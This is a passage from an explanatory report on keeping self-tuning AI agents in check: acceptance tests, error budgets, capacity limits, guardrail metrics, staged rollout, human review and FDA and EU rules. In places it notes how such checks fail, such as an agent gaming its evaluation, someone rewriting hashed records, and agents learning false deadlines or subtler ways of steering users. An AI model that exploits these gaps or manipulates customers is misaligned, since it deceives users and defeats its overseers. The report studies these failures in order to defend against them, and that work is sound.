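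A menu like this also limits how far the agent's replies can shift. If the model and the rest of the prompt stay fixed, each strategy always produces the same distribution of replies. So if no strategy becomes more than c times as likely, no reply does either, including replies that nobody has reviewed. With four strategies that start out equally likely, c is at most four, because no strategy can rise from 25% to more than 100%. However long the agent tunes itself, its expected harm therefore can't exceed four times that of the starting version in the same situations. This follows from the same inequality as the quantilizer guarantee, and it lets operators use a model that writes freely while limiting how far tuning can change its behaviour.

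Sengupta's full system gives up some of this protection, because other parts of it can change the prompt, the tools and the number of steps the agent may take. One component also pushes the probabilities slightly toward equality to keep every strategy in use, which would include any harmful one. Sengupta ran each configuration once on 52 coding tasks and counted how many it solved, which does not test whether the design prevents drift.

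Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, draw the line between people and machine more strictly. People fix the goal, the evaluation set, the compute budget, the permitted tasks and the conditions for release before a run begins. The system records cryptographic hashes, which act as fingerprints, of these settings and of the evaluation set, and checks them before every stage. The machine can choose only from a catalogue of features, and ordinary code decides what each choice does:

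θ′ = clip(θ + Δ(f))

Here f is the chosen feature, Δ(f) is the change that the code assigns to it, and θ is a set of seven training and data settings. Clipping keeps each setting within a fixed range, so repeated small changes cannot add up to a large one. The machine may adopt at most two features a round, plus one when it is idle. It can write notes suggesting new agents, but nothing acts on those notes.

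The test used a simulator with five shirt-folding tasks. With features available each round, all 50 runs reached the target success rate of 95%, using an average of 103 simulated GPU-hours. Without them, none of the 50 runs reached it within the budget of 160 GPU-hours. Ma and Wu designed the catalogue and tuned the simulator so that the target was reachable. The result therefore shows that a closed catalogue can leave room for useful change, but not that it usually will.

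The test included 176 outputs that broke the system's rules, mostly attempts to write to protected settings under varied capitalisation and nesting. The system handled all of them as specified and rejected all 70 corrupted records. But someone able to rewrite the entire history and recompute the hashes could still get past the check. A fixed table of rules, rather than a language model, chose the features, so nothing in the test was looking for a way around the guards.

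Keeping the evaluation fixed prevents the agent from lowering its standards, but the agent can still learn to game the evaluation. Ma and Wu acknowledge a mild form of this problem. The same noisy test was used to guide the changes, decide when to stop and pick the version to deliver, and no separate test was held back to check the result.

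## Tests and approvals before a change takes effect

A distance limit treats a clearer explanation and a false deadline the same if both move the agent equally far from its reference version. An acceptance test is meant to distinguish them by checking what each proposed change does before it takes effect.

### The steps of an acceptance test

Suppose a support agent proposes a new line for its own instructions. A sound test has four steps:

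1. The operator freezes the current version and the candidate, and fixes the score, the number of cases and the pass mark.
2. Both versions handle the same cases, none of which played any part in producing the change.
3. The operator compares the two scores case by case.
4. The candidate takes over if there is good evidence that it is better and good evidence that it does no harm. Otherwise the current version stays.

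Testing both versions on the same cases prevents one from winning because it got easier ones. Cases that both versions solve, or both fail, give no reason to prefer either, so the result depends on the cases that only one version solves. Some cases can't be repeated, such as a first message to a customer, so the operator has to assign customers to the two versions at random.

Fresh test cases matter because a change picked for its high score probably owes part of that score to luck. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained three variants of the current image classifier, picked the one that did best on a set of development images, and compared it with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. The first pick had gained 11.7 percentage points on the development images. On the fresh draws, it was right and the current model wrong 3,941 times,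 and the reverse happened 954 times, so it replaced the current model. The next pick had gained 0.4 points on the development images. In its fresh test the counts were 401 and 405, so the current model stayed.

### Algorithms that can decline to answer

Most learning algorithms return the solution that scored best, even if the evidence for it is weak. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) proposed algorithms that can return "no solution found" instead. They called these algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* (Thomas et al., 2019).

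The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which must not exceed zero, and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. An algorithm a that learns from data D must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For the invented renewal agent, g could be the increase in the refund rate over the current policy. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a policy that raises the refund rate. The company doesn't need to know any policy's refund rate in advance, because the algorithm estimates it and uses a statistical test to allow for error. If no policy passes the test, the company keeps its current one.

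Thomas and colleagues tested the idea by having algorithms adjust insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. A standard algorithm often made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward included a penalty for it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment with three to six months of data.

The guarantee covers only harms that the user has defined. Thomas and colleagues say their framework does not deal with undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Also, the probability δ applies only to a single run of the algorithm, but a self-tuning agent may run it every day.

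### An error budget for many edits

If 100 bad edits each have an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Accepting a bad edit also makes later tests easier to pass, because the next candidate only has to beat a worse version.

One solution is to divide a single error budget among all the edits, by allowing edit k a chance of wrongful acceptance of

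α_k = 0.05/(k(k + 1))

The first edit gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Each fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the sum is (1 − ½) + (½ − ⅓) + (⅓ − ¼) and so on. All but the first and last terms cancel, so the total never exceeds 5%. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the edits are related.

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) bases its acceptance test on such a budget. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for a complex learning system, so SGM uses statistical evidence instead. It reserves each edit's share of the budget before revealing any results, and a rejected edit still uses up its share. Restarting the system must not refill the budget.

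If each test is valid, the chance that SGM ever accepts an edit that is not an improvement is at most 5%. So as long as the score and the source of the cases stay the same, there is at least a 95% chance that the agent never gets worse on that score.

The drawback is that later edits need more evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many cases are enough with one simple test. For an 80% chance of accepting an edit that raises the success rate by two percentage points, the formula gives about 51,000 cases for the first edit, 82,000 for the tenth and 113,000 for the hundredth. More efficient tests need fewer. But if the evidence available for each test stays bounded in a certain technical sense, the expected number of edits SGM will ever accept is finite, so the agent eventually stops changing.

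Wu and colleagues' own simulations give only modest support for the overall budget. In one, a rule that accepted any edit that did better on eight cases made at least one bad choice in 76.5% of runs. SGM made none in 2,000 runs and finished with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but needed about nine times as many evaluations. A separate 5% test for each edit, with no overall budget, did just as well as SGM with fewer evaluations. In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Almost all the errors it prevented were edits with no effect, and SGM finished with lower scores because it also rejected useful edits. The guarantee over the agent's whole life requires the budget, but the budget did little to prevent harm in these simulations.

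### Checking results before the test is over

A standard test set to a 5% error rate achieves that rate only if the operator checks the result once, after a number of cases fixed in advance. If the operator checks ten times along the way and stops at the first passing result, the error rate rises to about 19%. An *anytime-valid* test stays within its stated error rate however often the operator checks.

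One such test works like a series of bets on the candidate. The stake starts at 1, and for each case the test multiplies it by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score minus the current version's (between −1 and 1) and λ is a fraction chosen beforehand. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The operator can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 1/α.

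With λ = ½, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Under the budget above, the first edit needs a stake of 40, which takes at least 10 wins. The tenth edit needs 2,200, which takes at least 19 wins, and the hundredth needs 202,000, which takes at least 31.

Sengupta applies anytime-valid tests to agents that edit their own harness. The current and candidate harnesses run the same tasks with the same random seeds, and the test calculates a lower bound on the candidate's average gain. It then subtracts an allowance in case the edit changes the conditions the agent works under, an effect described by Perdomo and colleagues' theory of performative prediction. If the result falls below a small tolerance, the system reports "no solution found" and keeps the current harness. The system issues a certificate for each decision, recording the evidence and how much of the error budget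 the test used.

The statistical components all have published proofs, but Sengupta only conjectures that combining them is safe. An agent that proposes its own edits may exploit any slack the test allows. The allowance for changed conditions also depends on a constant that nobody knows how to estimate reliably while the agent is running.

Sengupta left the harness test out of the full system's live runs because it took about 90 minutes a round, compared with 7 minutes for everything else. Without it, the system solved 34 of 52 coding tasks with GPT-5.5, while a control with the same scaffolding but none of the algorithms solved 29. With GLM 5.2, the system solved 28 and the control solved 24.

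In a separate run with only the harness test switched on, the test accepted no edits, so the agent had the same configuration as the control. It still solved 36 tasks, compared with the control's 29. Chance alone can apparently produce a difference of seven tasks, which is larger than the gain of five credited to the full system. These results don't establish that the system improves the agent, and they give no evidence on whether the harness test would stop a harmful edit.

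### Strict and lenient tests compared

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared five acceptance rules on question-answering and coding tasks. In each of 30 rounds, a program proposed a change to an agent's prompts, memory or workflow, and the rule judged it on examples from a pool of 200. The rules were:

- **Greedy** accepts any change that scores higher than the current version.
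- **PACE** applies an anytime-valid test to each change separately.
- **SGM-B** and **SGM-H** are two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's test, with an error budget for the whole run.
- **TRUST**, the paper's own method, limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious damage. It can therefore relax its standard after accepting other changes.

The table gives averages over three benchmarks and two models, with five runs of each combination.

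| Rule | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Improving changes accepted | Final gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| SGM-B | none accepted | 0% | 0 points |
| SGM-H | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

SGM-B accepted none of its 900 proposals, and SGM-H accepted three of its 900. A rule that rejects nearly everything is safe, but an operator who wants the agent to improve will probably switch it off.

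The greedy rule finished only about a point behind TRUST, although nearly half the changes it accepted were no improvement. It also accepted half of the good changes, which made up for most of the damage. The two rules differed more during the run, when the greedy rule's largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 points for TRUST. These drops matter if the agent is serving customers during the run.

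TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings used, the guarantee is that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower the score by ten points or more. A nine-point drop doesn't count against that limit, and several in a row could ruin the agent's performance.

Any test that tolerates small losses can let them accumulate. If each change may lower the score by up to two points, ten changes may lower it by twenty. In 2021, Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this gradual decline in repeatedly updated medical software, where it is known as *bio-creep*. One remedy is to test each candidate against the original reviewed version as well as the current one, which applies the idea of an anchored limit to results instead of behaviour.

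### The Two-Gate rule

Each test uses up part of an error budget. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, avoid this by limiting in advance what the agent can become. They treat the agent as choosing a predictor from a set, and measure the set's capacity by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the predictors in the set could label in every possible combination. A high-capacity set can fit almost any data, including noise, so a good score from one of its predictors proves little.

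The Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these tests:

- **Validation:** the new error rate on the validation cases is at least 2ε + τ lower than the old one.
- **Capacity:** the new set of predictors lies inside an envelope, fixed beforehand, with a capacity of at most K.

Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any predictor in the envelope. The rule requires a margin of 2ε because the old and new measurements could each be wrong by ε in opposite directions. The extra τ is then a real improvement. Because ε covers every predictor in the envelope at once, the operator can reuse the same validation cases for any number of edits. This holds only if the operator chose the envelope and both margins before seeing those cases.

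Up to a constant factor, ε is about √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation cases and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 100,000 cases and δ = 0.05, a capacity K of 10 gives a margin 2ε of about 2.3 percentage points. A capacity of 1,000 gives about 20 points, which few edits could beat. For a language model with billions of adjustable weights, the margin exceeds 100 points, so no edit could pass. The rule therefore suits an agent that tunes a few settings better than one that retrains itself.

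Wang and colleagues prove that some cap of this kind is necessary. An agent keeps its general guarantee that it can learn from data if and only if everything it could become has bounded capacity. Without a cap, it can keep making changes that each look beneficial until its validation results no longer predict how it will perform on new cases.

However, an agent that is able to learn can still behave badly. If an error means that a customer did not renew, switching the renewal agent from plain reminders to false deadlines lowers the error rate from 90% to 87%. A choice among three styles has very little capacity, so with 100,000 cases the switch could pass both gates. The guarantee would be correct, because false deadlines do raise renewals.

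The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, an assumption that fails if the agent changes its own audience. And it assumes that the agent cannot alter the gates, so the test's code, data and records must be out of its reach. SGM has the same requirement.

### Harm that the test leaves out

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, measured how often a change fixes one problem and causes another. Their agents worked on simulated office, command-line and customer-service tasks. When an agent's scores stalled or fell, it could write itself a rule to avoid repeating the failure.

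A separate program then tested the rule by replaying up to three earlier failures and up to two sessions with some good scores. The rule became permanent if it raised the relevant score on at least one failure by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no score on any replayed session fell by 0.05 or more.

The program rejected 383 rules based on replay. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the original failure but made something else worse, so testing only the original failure would have let them all through. Some of the 211 may have been harmless rules rejected by chance. Five sessions with four scores each give 20 comparisons, and if each score had a 5% chance of dropping that far by luck, a harmless rule would fail 64% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat the replays to check how consistent the results were.

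The main objection to any acceptance test is that it cannot detect harm outside its measures and cases. Tayebati and colleagues measured task completion and correct use of tools, among other things, and they acknowledge that their test would miss other kinds of harm. The rule that led Das and colleagues' agent to disclose a medical appointment might well have passed such a test, because a fuller note makes a task look more complete. To catch the rule, the test would have needed both a measure of privacy and at least one replayed case in which the agent messages somebody who shouldn't know about the appointment.

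The program could not replay command-line tasks, because repeating one meant rebuilding its whole environment. Instead, it checked the next three sessions to see whether the original failure came back. It did not check for damage elsewhere, and it rejected no rules on those tasks.

Rules that pass tests one at a time can also do harm together. In one run, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna performed slightly better than an unmodified copy at first and slightly worse by the end, as its active rules grew from about 13 to 70. The program retested stored cases with all the rules in force, but these tests did not detect the decline, which was small and spread over many tasks. The rules may have contradicted each other, or the agent may have had too much to read.

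Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would produce. No comparison group kept the agents' rules without testing them, so the results don't show whether testing caused the gains. The harness raised total spending by 72%, and tasks took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a second measure, such as complaints or refunds, that must not get worse while the agent raises the outcome metric. Adding one means the test covers some of what the outcome metric omits. Bing's team used measures of user engagement this way when it looked for ways to earn more from ads.

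Many operators put the burden of proof on the wrong side when they use guardrails, accepting a change unless complaints show a statistically significant rise. Suppose a new message raises the complaint rate from 1% to 1.2%. With 1,000 customers in each group, a standard one-sided test would detect the increase only about 11% of the time, so the harmful message would usually pass. It would pass even more often in a smaller test.

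A safer test requires evidence that complaints have *not* risen by more than a stated margin. If the margin is 0.2 percentage points and the new message is harmless, the company needs about 31,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of passing. A small company may not have that many customers, and would then have to keep its current message or accept a wider margin.

Adding more guardrails covers more kinds of harm but blocks more good changes. If ten independent guardrails each have a 5% false-alarm rate, together they block about 40% of harmless changes. The tuning loop also selects for behaviour that the guardrails fail to detect. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, filtering led a chatbot to learn subtler ways of steering its users.

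### Staged release and rollback

Even a good test uses past or simulated cases, so a cautious operator first releases a new version to a small share of users. If 1% of customers get it for a week, a serious fault during that week affects only those customers. The operator then widens the release to perhaps 10%, and to everyone if the version stays within its guardrails.

A small first stage can miss a rare fault. If a new version seriously misleads one customer in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that it misleads none of the first thousand. A short stage can miss harm that takes time to appear. If customers start asking for refunds after a month, a release that reaches everyone within two weeks will be complete before the problem shows. The length of each stage should therefore depend on how long the harm takes to appear, which may be much longer than the loop takes to produce its next version.

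Rollback means restoring an earlier version after something goes wrong. It is quick if the operator keeps every version together with its instructions, memory and tools. Restoring only the model would leave a harmful saved rule in place. The operator also has to set aside data collected under the bad version, or the loop could learn the same behaviour from it again.

Rollback restores the agent but does not undo what the agent has done. Suppose the renewal company sends 10,000 messages at launch and another 10,000 after each update. By the eighth update, about 9,300 customers will have received a false deadline, and some will have paid because of it. The company can apologise and offer refunds, but it cannot unsend the messages. Tayebati and colleagues note that their harness does not protect against irreversible actions. Payments, deletions and disclosures of private information therefore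 have to be checked before they happen.

### Human approval

A human reviewer can recognise a harm that nobody thought to measure. Anyone at the renewal company who read "this price ends tonight" would know whether it was true. Human approval works best for changes that people can read, such as a new message or a line in the instructions. When the change is to a model's weights, a reviewer can do little except read samples of the new version's output.

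The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. The agents in the self-healing experiments proposed 2,306 rules over 16 runs, or about 144 per run. At ten minutes a rule, a reviewer would have spent about 24 hours on each run. An operator whose agent proposes changes quickly will be tempted to skim them, and a reviewer who has approved a hundred harmless edits may not read the next one closely.

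People also approve changes that don't work. In Sengupta's system, many of the agent's code edits failed to apply. The system tried stripping stray formatting marks from 34 failed edits, but this fixed none of them, even though the obvious explanation was that the model had copied those marks into the edits. A reviewer would probably have approved the repair because it sounded right. Reviewers are better at judging whether a change is acceptable than at predicting whether it will help, so an operator should have both a review and a test.

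To save time, an operator can require human approval only for the changes that could do the most damage. An agent might be free to change how often it uses each approved text, but need approval to add a new text, use a new tool or access more customer data. The reviewer also needs the authority to stop a release, because favourable numbers can otherwise outweigh a tester's doubts, as they did before OpenAI's April 2025 update.

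### Changes agreed in advance with the FDA

Medical device regulators already use a rule of this kind. In the United States, a manufacturer may need a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before significantly changing a device, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission each time. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

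The guidance calls for three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

For example, the manufacturer of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new models of scanner. If the retrained version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to detect tumours, would need a separate review. The plan may cover updates the software makes automatically as well as those people carry out.

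The law also guards against one form of gradual decline. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one the manufacturer has since changed under the plan.

These plans combine a restricted list of changes, a test fixed in advance, and human approval of both. They are easier to write for a stroke detector than for a sales agent, because doctors can independently confirm whether a patient had a stroke. A company that tunes an agent on renewals has no equally reliable record of whether its customers were well served. The FDA's rules apply only to medical devices.

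### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Such a system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and needs a new one after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider had determined them by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

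Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The Act does not prescribe a particular test or limit on change. The article's wording clearly covers a system that learns from its own biased decisions, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that learns to mislead everyone equally.

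These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The high-risk rules would usually cover an agent that decides who sees a job advertisement, but normally not one that writes renewal messages for a streaming service, however it tunes itself. The advertising agent might learn from early clicks that men respond more often to an engineering job, and so show the advertisement to fewer women. It would then collect less data on women who might have applied, making the early pattern harder to correct. From December 2027, its provider will have to show how the design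 prevents or reduces this.
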